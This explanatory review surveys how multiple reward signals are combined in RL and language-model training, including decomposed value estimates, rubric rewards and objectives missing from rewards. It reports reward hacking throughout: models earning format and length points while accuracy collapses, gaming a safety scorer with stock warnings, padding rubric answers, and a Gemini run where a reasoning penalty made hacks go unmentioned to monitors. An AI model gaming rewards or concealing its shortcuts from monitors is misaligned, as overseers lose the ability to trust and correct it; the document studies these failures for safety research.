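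A policy can raise its combined score without improving in the way its developers wanted. One way is to focus on the qualities that are easiest to improve. If format and brevity are easy and correctness is hard, the policy can gain more by perfecting format and brevity and neglecting correctness. This can happen even when every scorer is accurate, because the problem is how the scores are combined.

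The other is to fool the least reliable scorer. Suppose the third head in the table measures safety, and the model learns to add a stock warning that raises this head's score from 0.3 to 0.8 without making the answer any safer. The trick raises the combined reward by 0.17 under the mean and by 0.5 under the minimum. A real improvement in safety would also raise the reward three times as much under the minimum, so the minimum helps only if the lowest-scoring head is accurate.

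The other heads can't detect the trick because they measure other things. Taking the minimum does protect against a head that scores everything too high, since that head will rarely be the lowest. As in an ensemble, the heads also need comparable scales. HelpSteer2 answers averaged 3.6 for coherence but 1.7 for complexity, so complexity would often be the lowest raw rating, even though maximizing it isn't a goal in itself.

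### Short, tidy and wrong

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded a model learning to give short, well-formatted answers that were usually wrong. Points for format and length were easier to earn than points for accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics problems using GRPO with eight answers per problem. An answer could earn up to 1 point each for accuracy, format and length, with equal weight. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so the combined score for format and length must have risen from 1.19 to 1.88 out of 2.

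Suppose seven answers in a group are short, tidy and wrong, and one is correct but long and untidy. The seven score 2 points each and the correct one scores 1. Its advantage is −2.47, so training pushes the model away from the only correct answer in the group. GDPO would give it the same advantage, because +2.47 for accuracy and −2.47 each for format and length add up to −2.47.

Recovery is difficult because GRPO compares answers only within a group, so the accuracy reward has no effect in groups with no correct answer. Yuan and colleagues call this *shortcut lock-in*. If every problem were equally hard, about 9% of groups would contain no correct answer at 25.8% accuracy, and 47% would contain none at 9% accuracy.

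Their remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection or AMRP, changes the weights during training. It raises the weight on a reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates a lot or has stopped improving. The part for lagging rewards is

Sᵢ = ln(1 + e^(5(average of all rewards − average of reward i)))

If format and length both average 0.94 and accuracy averages 0.09, S is 2.89 for accuracy and 0.22 for each of the others. Scaling these values to add up to 3 gives weights of about 2.6 for accuracy and 0.2 each for format and length. The short wrong answer now gets a reward of 0.4, and the untidy correct one gets 2.6.

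The table gives results in percent on three tests, MATH, AMC and AIME. AIME, a competition for strong American school students, is the hardest.

| Weights | AIME accuracy | AIME format | Accuracy, three tests | Mean of accuracy, format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.04 | 8.96 | 55.92 | 45.97 |
| Fixed and equal | 6.77 | 93.44 | 37.53 | 75.35 |
| Favour the lowest reward | 5.31 | 97.19 | 43.52 | 79.15 |
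| Favour the fastest-improving reward | 17.92 | 91.35 | 51.15 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 31.98 | 42.71 | 60.72 | 66.75 |

Training with fixed weights destroyed most of the model's ability on AIME. AMRP improved it but did worse on format and length. If accuracy, format and length count equally, fixed weights score higher, 75.35 to 66.75. So fixed weights failed partly because they treated the three as equally important, when the researchers mostly wanted accuracy.

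The results on MATH, the easiest test, are better evidence that fixed weights can trap a model in a worse policy. The fixed-weight model averaged 2.65 points out of 3 on the sum it was trained to maximize, while AMRP reached 2.72 on the same sum.

It's less clear that the weights have to adapt. Yuan and colleagues also tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, and AIME accuracy reached only 12.19%. But those weights give the short wrong answer and the untidy correct one the same score of 1.5. A fixed mix with more weight on accuracy would have been a fairer comparison, but they don't report one.

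The results also depended on the training algorithm. With equal fixed weights, AIME accuracy stayed at 20.00% under both GDPO and PPO, compared with 6.77% under GRPO. AMRP's gain in average accuracy shrank from 23 points under GRPO to 5 under GDPO and 3 under PPO. A second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, improved its average accuracy from 8.49% to 15.87% under fixed weights. AMRP's default settings were the best of those the researchers tried on these same tests, and the worst setting scored 54.45%, slightly below the untrained model.

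The method also improved answers to questions that require citations, but made little difference on open-ended questions, where the rewards were ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The Qwen model's overall score on the open-ended questions rose from 78.92 to 79.50. The three ArmoRM scores mostly rise and fall together, which leaves little imbalance to correct. The test scores came from the same ArmoRM heads, so this result can't show whether the answers got better or only scored higher on ArmoRM.

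### Normalizing before adding

Liu and colleagues developed GDPO because GRPO's normalization discards information. Suppose a group has two answers scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and the worse answer satisfies neither. GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the better answer satisfies one reward or both. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the better answer satisfies both.

The other example for GDPO is less convincing. Two answers satisfy only the first reward and a third satisfies only the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are zero. GDPO's separately normalized scores are not zero, but with equal weights they cancel when added, because each answer scores as far above average on one reward as it does below average on the other. Normalizing separately preserves more distinctions, but adding the scores still erases some of them.

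In training, GDPO did better than GRPO on most measures. On tool use, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs. On mathematics, both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while accuracy dropped, and GDPO recovered more of the accuracy afterwards. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME also show the effect of making the length reward conditional:

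| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last version beat the original model. Changing the weights was much less effective. Cutting the weight on the plain length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the length limit, and the rate changed clearly only at 0.25. Once the length reward depended on correctness, lowering its weight steadily relaxed the limit. Developers who use weights to set priorities may therefore find that the weights have almost no effect until they are extreme.

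Other teams have not always found an advantage for GDPO. In *CONCUR*, GDPO scored about 0.5 and 1.7 points higher than GRPO on writing for two models and 1.2 points lower for the third. On medical questions, Montero and colleagues found that GRPO with a single weighted total matched or beat GDPO's best score at all three model sizes they tried.

### Soft minimums on medical questions

Averaging the normalized scores still lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. Montero and colleagues replaced GDPO's average with the soft minimum and tested it on medical prompts that each came with 5 to 17 criteria. An AI judge decided whether an answer met each criterion. They raised k from 0.5 to 2 during training, so the rule began close to the mean and then put more weight on the lowest scores.

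They ran each method five times and tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical questions. The table gives the average best score during training and the average score at the end:

| Method | 7B, best | 7B, end | 14B, best | 14B, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Minimum | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
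| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

The soft minimum clearly beat GDPO, which nearly collapsed by the end of training. A judge that gives each answer a single overall score is the more important comparison for separate rewards. At 14 billion parameters, the soft minimum's best score was 0.012 higher than the single-score judge's, which is within the variation between runs. At 7 billion, the single-score judge finished slightly ahead. A separate penalty on the variance did about as well as the soft minimum at 7 billion and worse at 14 billion.

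GDPO may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers multiplied the scores by priority weights, such as 1 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones, before normalizing. For a yes-or-no criterion, normalizing cancels the weight, so an optional criterion counted as much as an essential one. When they applied the weights after normalizing, in a single run at 7 billion parameters, GDPO finished at 0.213 instead of 0.026, compared with 0.204 for the soft minimum in the same set of runs. They had also chosen the schedule for k on this same medical task, without a separate development set, and results varied widely between neighbouring schedules.

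Their test of an unreliable scorer is directly relevant to the trick with the safety head. In training runs with 3 billion parameters, they replaced one criterion's verdicts with coin flips. Under the hard minimum, that criterion's share of the weight rose from 0.92 to 2.10 times an equal share. Under the soft minimum, it rose only from 1.01 to 1.19. Neither rule can detect that the scorer is broken. A random verdict is often the lowest score an answer receives, and both rules give the most weight to the lowest score.

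Any damage to the final HealthBench scores was too small to detect. But a model can't learn to exploit random errors. Montero and colleagues point out that they did not test errors a model can exploit, such as a judge always accepting a stock warning.

### Following the reward that is improving

AMRP gives more weight to rewards that lag, while *MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does nearly the opposite. It trains models to play characters, and GPT-4o scores each answer for basic dialogue, knowledge of the character and style. These qualities can conflict. For example, a long answer with bullet points shows a lot of knowledge but doesn't sound like a 17-year-old character.

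At each step, MOA fits a straight line to the recent averages of each reward and gives the most weight to the reward furthest above its trend. It then sets the advantage to zero for answers that rank high overall but low on the most heavily weighted reward. Liao and colleagues prove that, over one small step, this weighting improves the policy faster than equal weights do. They assume that improving one reward does not affect the others, which excludes the conflicts that MOA is meant to handle.

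An 8-billion-parameter model trained with MOA scored 4.75 out of 5 on the role-playing benchmark PersonaGym, against 4.34 with plain GRPO. Most of the gain came from two other parts of MOA, prompting the model to think in character before it answers and adding one answer from GPT-4o to each group of 16. With those changes and ordinary weights, the model scored 4.70. On a second benchmark, RoleMRC, adding the multi-objective part to those changes raised the score from 0.71 to 0.75. GPT-4o was the judge in both training and testing, but with Claude as the test judge, the MOA model and GPT-4o tied at 4.66, consistent with the original finding that they perform comparably.

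In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a simpler rule that favours the fastest-improving reward beat fixed weights on mathematics but did much worse than them on questions that require citations. Neither this rule nor one that favours the lagging reward is a safe default.

### Correlated rewards, tuned baselines and small models

Weights are also a less reliable guide to how closely the combined reward follows each component when the components are correlated. If two normalized rewards have weights w₁ and w₂ and correlation ρ, the covariance between their weighted sum and the second reward is w₂ + ρw₁. With weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format and a correlation of 0.9, the sum's covariance is 1.27 with accuracy and 1.2 with format, so it follows format almost as closely even though format has less than a third of accuracy's weight.

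Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, tried to remove this overlap by decorrelating the rewards before adding them. On tool use with three or four rewards, their method earned more training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, by almost 4%, but its accuracy on new problems was slightly lower. With two nearly identical rewards, the correction gave the less important one a negative weight, and the model learned to break the required format, lowering its format reward from 0.67 to 0.13.

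This is a reason to distrust comparisons that rely on training reward. Comparisons in which one method was tuned more carefully than the other are also suspect. Some gains are mainly in speed. *SAW* (2026), which reweights rewards according to the stage of training, improved tool use only modestly over GDPO because both rewards had nearly reached their maximum with either method. It helped more on summaries, where the rewards had not levelled off.

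All these methods combine the rewards before assigning credit to the parts of an answer. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) points out that most of them give every token the same advantage, so the penalty for a missing tag at the end also lowers the probability of the sound reasoning before it. Its method keeps the rewards separate and assigns each to the tokens it concerns. None of these methods can account for a quality that no head measures.

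The models in these comparisons of combining rules had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A more capable model would solve more of the problems, so its groups of answers would more often include a correct one, and training would be less likely to favor short wrong answers. It might also be better at finding answers that a weak judge overrates. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

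## Studies of whether separate value estimates can be read

One of Byrnes's reasons for splitting a future system's reward was that a single value doesn't show why an agent prefers an option. The slides for *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) give an example in which a developer wants to know why such an agent chose one action over another. The developer can see only that the chosen action had a predicted value of 243.74839 and the other had 239.25245. With separate values, the developer might see that the chosen action was slower but safer. This works only if people can understand the separate values and the values accurately describe what the agent is doing.

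### Splitting the difference between two actions

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from a separate value, Q_c(s, a), for each type of reward c. To explain why the agent prefers action a₁ to a₂, they subtract one set of values from the other:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut across a busy yard or go round by the road:

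| Reward type | Shortcut | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving on time | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Saving battery | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Smooth ride | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Collisions | −6 | −1 | −5 |
| Disturbing pedestrians | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | +2 |

The robot takes the shortcut, which scores 2 higher. Some agents have a dozen or more reward types, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also look for the fewest reasons that justify the choice. The shortcut's disadvantages add up to 6. Its largest advantage is only 4, but its two largest, time and battery, add up to 7, so the explanation can leave out the smooth ride. To show why the robot needs both, the method removes the smaller one, which leaves 4, and finds the fewest disadvantages that add up to more than that. Collisions alone are enough, at 5. The short explanation is that the shortcut saves enough time and battery to make up for the risk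 of a collision.

An explanation based on component values is only as good as those values. The researchers tested several training rules on a small grid where they could calculate the true values. The values were almost exactly right when components learned from the whole agent's next action, as in Q-decomposition, and far off when they learned by HRA's Q-learning rule. The HRA agent stood right below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its values explained why, because the gold component predicted that the agent would still collect gold after any move that didn't end the game.

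The method also exposed two problems that a single value estimate would have hidden, both in agents trained to land a simulated spacecraft gently in Lunar Lander. Even close to the ground, the agents' choices depended almost entirely on *shaping rewards* and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. Designers add shaping rewards to guide learning, for example by rewarding the agent for getting nearer to the pad. The HRA agent also predicted large positive values for rewards that could only be negative, an error that the researchers traced to the training algorithm.

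### What people learn from the bars

These discoveries came from experts studying their own agents, whereas *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of four conditions. Some participants saw only the game, and others also saw bars for six types of predicted reward, maps of the parts of the input that most affected the predictions, or both. At each decision point, participants guessed the agent's next target before they saw its choice and the explanation.

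Afterwards, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions. People who saw both bars and maps scored significantly higher than those who saw only the game (p = 0.005). People who saw only bars or only maps did not, but everyone who saw bars, with or without maps, scored higher as a group than everyone who didn't (p = 0.012).

The explanations did not reliably help people predict the agent's moves. At three decision points, people with both kinds of explanation were the least accurate and people with neither were the most accurate. The group without explanations relied on simple rules, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy, while some people with both tried to weigh everything they had seen. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

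The bars did show something that the agent's behaviour didn't, which was that it expected large losses from damaging friendly forts even when it was about to attack an enemy. The trained agent never seemed to attack friends if it had another choice, but it had sometimes done so at random during training, and its value estimates still reflected those accidents. Only eight participants noticed this "paranoia". All eight had seen the bars, which is encouraging for inspection, but most of the roughly 60 people who saw the bars missed it.

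Bar charts of an agent's separate value estimates help people judge its priorities. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022), 127 people judged simulated drivers and 159 judged Pac-Man agents, all trained with different priorities. The bars improved accuracy in both studies. One driver earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. People who saw the bars ranked its priorities correctly 44 to 55% of the time, depending on which scenes they saw, compared with 18 to 26% for people who watched videos without bars.

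Septon and colleagues suspect that the bars suited this task unusually well, since a chart of expected rewards comes close to showing the agent's priorities directly. People with bars were also no more confident or satisfied than people who watched videos of the agent's most important decisions, so overseers may be poor judges of how well they understand an agent. Because the agents learned by HRA's rule and chose actions by adding the values in the bars, the bars correctly showed what determined each choice, but they could be wrong about what would happen next.

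### Developers' diagnostic tools

OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2 at a professional level, had additional outputs for people to read. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes small networks that took the agent's memory as input and predicted whether the team would win, how rich each character would end up and which enemy buildings it would help destroy. Each training segment covered only 30 seconds of play, so when the outcome came later, the networks learned from their own prediction at the end of the segment, as a value function does. Most of the networks had no effect on the agent's learning.

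The developers used the win prediction to choose characters, which the agent had never learned to do. They calculated it for all 4,900,896 possible match-ups in advance. In a game against the world champions, the humans' first pick raised the agent's predicted chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%.

The building predictions seemed to show what the agent intended. In the same game, two characters approached a tower and their predictions of destroying it rose, then fell to zero when human players chased them away. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, found signs of such plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead and took this as evidence of planning, although some predictions were wrong, including one that a character would die when it actually escaped. But an experienced spectator can also guess which tower will fall from where everyone is standing.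 The study compared only versions of the agent from different stages of training. Comparing these networks with one that saw only the state of the game would help to separate the agent's plans from ordinary forecasting.

MacGlashan and colleagues, at Sony AI, used separate value estimates to fix problems in agents. In Lunar Lander, the simulator gave the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and nothing the agent could observe changed in the meantime, so the predicted reward stayed flat even as the reward got closer. When the researchers added a timer to the agent's inputs, the correlation between the predicted and actual reward in this period rose from 0.521 to 0.996. In another case, a two-legged robot stood still early in training because the predicted penalty for falling outweighed any expected progress. The robot walked sooner when the researchers started the falling penalty at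 1% of its full weight and gradually raised it.

They found that a component can have a large value without affecting the agent's choice. If the delivery robot expected 50 points for staying switched on whichever route it took, that would be its tallest bar, but the robot would choose the same route without it. Their *influence* measure therefore estimates how much the agent's action would change if one component were removed.

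Keeping separate values slowed training. An ordinary agent completed 174 training steps per second, and a version with separate values completed 142. The version that reliably matched the ordinary agent's performance completed only 26, because it also had to resolve conflicts between the components' updates. This overhead is much larger than the few percent that Byrnes guessed, though the networks were tiny and a better algorithm might reduce it.

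Several of the same researchers worked on GT Sophy, which races cars in the game Gran Turismo. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) reports that a week before its first public races in 2021, the agent was crashing into opponents on purpose. The problem showed up in test races, and human testers warned that it would get the agent disqualified. The team changed the reward and trained new agents within the week. Of the cases here, this comes closest to catching a bad motive before it did harm, and people found it by watching what the agent did.

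Developers still use separate values. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a driving agent with eight value outputs that share one discount factor and add up to the ordinary value. These outputs are used for diagnostics and to structure the value network's training, while the policy follows a single scalar, much as Byrnes proposed.

### Reward heads and rubric scores

Separate scores can also expose problems in language-model training. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubric scores into scores for narrower qualities and found that some fell systematically while the total rose, much as accuracy fell in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

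Such a breakdown is less useful if the scores aren't separate. Human graders often let an overall impression affect every score, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this for AI and human graders of the same two sets of essays, on a scale where 0 means no halo. On one set, the median AI judge had a halo of 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. AI judges seem to keep scores apart better than people do, but not completely. In its main runs, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore has judges score one criterion at a time.

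The numbers assigned to rubric levels can also influence a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering without changing the descriptions, so that the best description might have the lowest number. It then converted the scores back and compared them with the original ones, allowing for the judges' normal inconsistency. The change affected every judge to some degree.

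A reward model's score is an exact sum of contributions from the parts of its network, but those contributions don't necessarily show which parts caused the score. *reward-lens* tested this by replacing a part's activity with its activity on a different answer and measuring how much the score changed. The size of a part's contribution did not predict the change. The average rank correlation was −0.027 for ArmoRM, which has 19 heads, and −0.256 for a model with a single score. *reward-lens* treats ArmoRM's heads as one average by default, so this result doesn't show that any particular head is mislabelled.

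### What a label leaves open

Suppose a developer trains a head called "honesty" on human ratings. Raters give 3 to an answer that admits ignorance and 4 to a confident falsehood that they can't check. A head that learns these ratings perfectly will score the falsehood higher, even though it is less honest. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model that predicts preferences from named concepts, and reports that it is easier to interpret than the baselines. This model also learns its concepts from labelled examples, so it could have the same problem.

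When heads compute their scores from the same features, one head's score can also reflect qualities that another head is meant to measure. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) analyses a design with such shared features. Suppose the correctness score is 0.8 × accuracy + 0.6 × polish. Raising polish by 1 then raises the correctness score by 0.6, even if every fact stays the same. Adding more heads may make this worse. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubrics with more dimensions give those dimensions more ways to interfere with one another.

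Even an accurate value estimate doesn't show how the agent will achieve the predicted outcome. If the delivery robot's collision value is learned from a bump sensor, it will predict no penalties for either a careful route or a reckless one with the sensor unplugged, so both plans will have the same bar. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert support using several objectives for safety, but concede that this may not make an agent's behaviour easier to predict, because the objectives can combine in so many ways.

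*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a practical example from training on medical consultations. The answers' score for covering the expected content rose by five points, while their score for appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting level. The decline appeared only on criteria that the researchers had kept out of training.

### An experiment on early warning

None of these studies tested whether inspection catches a bad motive before the agent acts on it. To test this, researchers could train many pairs of language models on the same tasks. One model in each pair would have a sound reward, and the other would have a reward with an exploitable flaw, such as a judge that accepts any claim to have checked the work. Auditors would examine both models at regular points in training, without knowing which is which, and report any suspicions. Some auditors would see only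 sample answers, some would also see a single predicted value for each answer, and some would see the answers with several separate predicted values instead.

The experiment also needs an independent measure of when the cheating starts. One such measure, from *Rubric Dropout*, is the fraction of criteria that the training judge passes but a stronger judge rejects. Inspection would succeed if auditors given the separate value estimates reported cheating before this fraction began to rise, did so more often than the other auditors, and raised no more false alarms about the sound models.

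Some of the planted flaws should have no matching head, because developers can't label a motive they haven't thought of. Another group of auditors should get predictions read from the memory of an ordinary agent trained on a single scalar reward, as was done with OpenAI Five. If this group spotted the cheating just as early, developers could get the warning without splitting the reward.

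## Objectives missing from the list: proofs, experiments and field reports

An agent with twenty separate values has no value for a twenty-first quality that nobody thought of. Training pushes it to give up some of that quality whenever doing so improves the twenty, and a better rule for combining the twenty doesn't prevent this.

### The omitted-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this does serious harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's reward covers only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes draw on shared resources, so continuing to raise one eventually lowers another. The robot maximizes its reward and has no other aim.

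Suppose a gardening robot has 10 litres of water a day to divide between tomatoes and roses, and its reward is the number of litres that reach the tomatoes. The owner's benefit is ln t + ln r, where t and r are the litres for tomatoes and roses. Doubling a plant's water always adds the same benefit, so each extra litre is worth less than the one before. At first, most of the water goes to the roses:

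| Litres for tomatoes (the robot's reward) | Litres for roses | Owner's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The robot helps at first because the tomatoes were short of water. By the third row, the owner's benefit is back at its starting level, and it then falls without limit as the roses' share of the water approaches zero.

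Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its minimum there. If the roses still had some water, the robot could raise its reward by moving a little of it to the tomatoes, so it would not have settled yet.

This need not be bad. If a litre were always worth 1 on the tomatoes and 0.5 on the roses, giving the tomatoes all the water would be the best plan. The second theorem identifies the harmful cases using the set of possible states that are at least as good for the person as a given level of benefit u. If this set is bounded for every u, meaning that going far enough in any direction is either impossible or worse than u, then optimizing any incomplete reward eventually takes the person below u, provided that an unlisted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is unbounded for some u, at least one incomplete reward avoids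 this outcome. Diminishing returns are enough to make the set bounded under mild conditions, and most things people care about have diminishing returns.

Adding more heads doesn't change the result unless they add every missing objective to the list. The theorem covers every continuous rule that rises with each listed attribute, including weighted sums and soft minimums. If the reward were the smaller of the amounts of water given to the tomatoes and the beans, the robot would give 5 litres to each of them and still give none to the roses.

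Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the reward covers only the first two. In the simulation, the overall benefit rose for a while, levelled off and then fell. The same thing happened when the reward covered any other pair of attributes.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a related argument about workers in 1991. Suppose a teacher's job is to raise test scores and encourage curiosity, but the school can measure only the scores. On a fixed salary, the teacher works a comfortable number of hours and doesn't much mind how to split them between the two. With a bonus for scores, the teacher gives up money by spending time on curiosity, and so shifts hours to test practice. If the school badly needs both scores and curiosity,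 a fixed salary can be the better contract, even if the school can measure scores perfectly.

A reinforcement learner learns nothing from a constant reward, so it has no equivalent of a teacher's fixed salary. A language model's closest equivalent to a teacher's professional habits is what it learned before reinforcement learning, and the usual penalty for drifting from the original model protects some of that. The theorem doesn't include this penalty, and it describes the limit of endless optimization, whereas real training runs stop.

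### Rubrics that reward coverage

Training on rubrics comes close to testing the theorem, because the reward is an explicit list of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even a strong judge didn't make up for what the rubric left out. Judges given the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but their factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality had declined.

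Most of the gains came on criteria that an answer can meet just by including something. The reward formula allows for criteria that describe faults, but every criterion in these data described something desirable. If a sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion and a 30% chance of being false, adding it can raise the reward and can't lower it, unless a criterion rules out that particular error, so training favours adding it. Gains on criteria about what an answer includes went with longer answers, more claims and lower ratings from the judges without a rubric, though this is only a correlation. Bias in those judges is unlikely to explain the lower ratings, because AI judges usually favour long answers.

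The same researchers propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. It measures how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble the ones it writes with the rubric in its prompt. Over four training runs, it correlated strongly with the stronger judges' scores (0.91 to 0.97), but those judges were also using the rubric. A model that had fully absorbed an incomplete rubric would get a perfect score on this measure.

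Xia and colleagues measured how incomplete the lists are. They sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five broad qualities, such as factual reliability and communication style, and found that a single prompt's rubric could cover as few as two. Conciseness was a small part of the list, and it fell steadily as the total score rose, because the model met more criteria by adding redundant points. On Arena-Hard, a test of overall quality on difficult chat prompts, the model scored 61.75 before training, peaked at 70.79 and averaged 67.41 over the last third of training. As with the gardening robot, training helped at first and then did harm, but it stopped while most of the gain remained.

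Several teams have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups related criteria into dimensions that an answer has to satisfy jointly. *Rubric Dropout* ignores a random part of the rubric at each step, so the model can't rely on any particular criterion. Both methods can reduce hacking of the listed criteria, but neither adds criteria for qualities the rubric leaves out.

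### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that Google doesn't penalize what its models write there. As an example of why, they describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning by mistake.

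Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

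If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, from 100 to 126, then silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Much of the 61% drop would then come from a change in how the model wrote about its hacks. Someone monitoring the run by searching for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

To see why the penalty has this effect, suppose a successful shortcut gets a reward of 1, an honest attempt gets the same reward 40% of the time, and mentioning a shortcut reduces the reward by 0.8. The expected reward is then 0.2 for an open shortcut, 0.4 for an honest attempt and 1 for a silent shortcut, so the penalty makes honest work better than an open shortcut but leaves the silent shortcut best. The reward omitted openness about shortcuts, and the model gave it up without needing to free any shared resource.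 Leaving an objective out of the reward can therefore do damage even where the theorem's resource constraint doesn't apply.

Similar accidents at other companies have not all had such clear effects. OpenAI found that in some of its training runs, the AI graders that set the reward had also seen the models' reasoning. It presented evidence that the reasoning had not become less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function in the training of Claude Mythos and affected two other models before anyone noticed. The effect may depend on how strongly the reward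 penalizes the reasoning. Google's run penalized it directly, but a grader that sees the reasoning and rarely marks it down gives the model little incentive to hide anything.

### Protecting what the reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot must leave every unlisted attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a real gain. In the garden, this rule would keep the roses alive but stop the robot from doing anything useful, because all the water is already in use. A bigger difficulty is making an agent preserve things nobody has listed.

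*Attainable utility preservation*, proposed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses many learned values for this. The agent learns values for a set of auxiliary goals, which can even be random, and is penalized when an action changes how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. The idea suits a puzzle that Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas describe in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. An agent has to move a box out of its way, and it can push the box into a corner, where the box stays for good, or take a longer route and push it sideways. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to have the box back where it started. Pushing the box into the corner lowers that goal's value from 0.9 to 0, while pushing it sideways lowers the value only to 0.8. If the penalty equals the change, the agent takes the longer route unless the extra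 steps reduce its reward by more than 0.8.

This protects well against irreversible damage to the surroundings. It does much less to improve writing, because a padded medical answer doesn't take away any ability the model had before.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. For example, a robot whose reward was written for crossing grass and gravel might later come to a marsh. The training yard had no marsh, so the designer would have written the same reward whether or not they wanted the robot to avoid marshes. The robot therefore remains as unsure about marshes as it was at the start. If it thinks there is an even chance that crossing carries a penalty of 10, it goes round, because saving two steps isn't worth the risk. The paper's experiments suggest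 that this approach can reduce side effects and reward hacking.

The robot can do this only if it already considers rewards in which marshes matter. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes this assumption explicit by giving the agent a prior over possible true rewards, which it can update. Someone still has to supply a list of features but no longer needs to know their weights.

Inverse reward design also assumes that the written reward led to good behaviour in training. If the roses died in the training garden and the designer kept the reward anyway, the robot would take this as evidence that roses don't matter. Rubric training often goes wrong on the training prompts themselves, so the method would probably lead to the wrong conclusion there.

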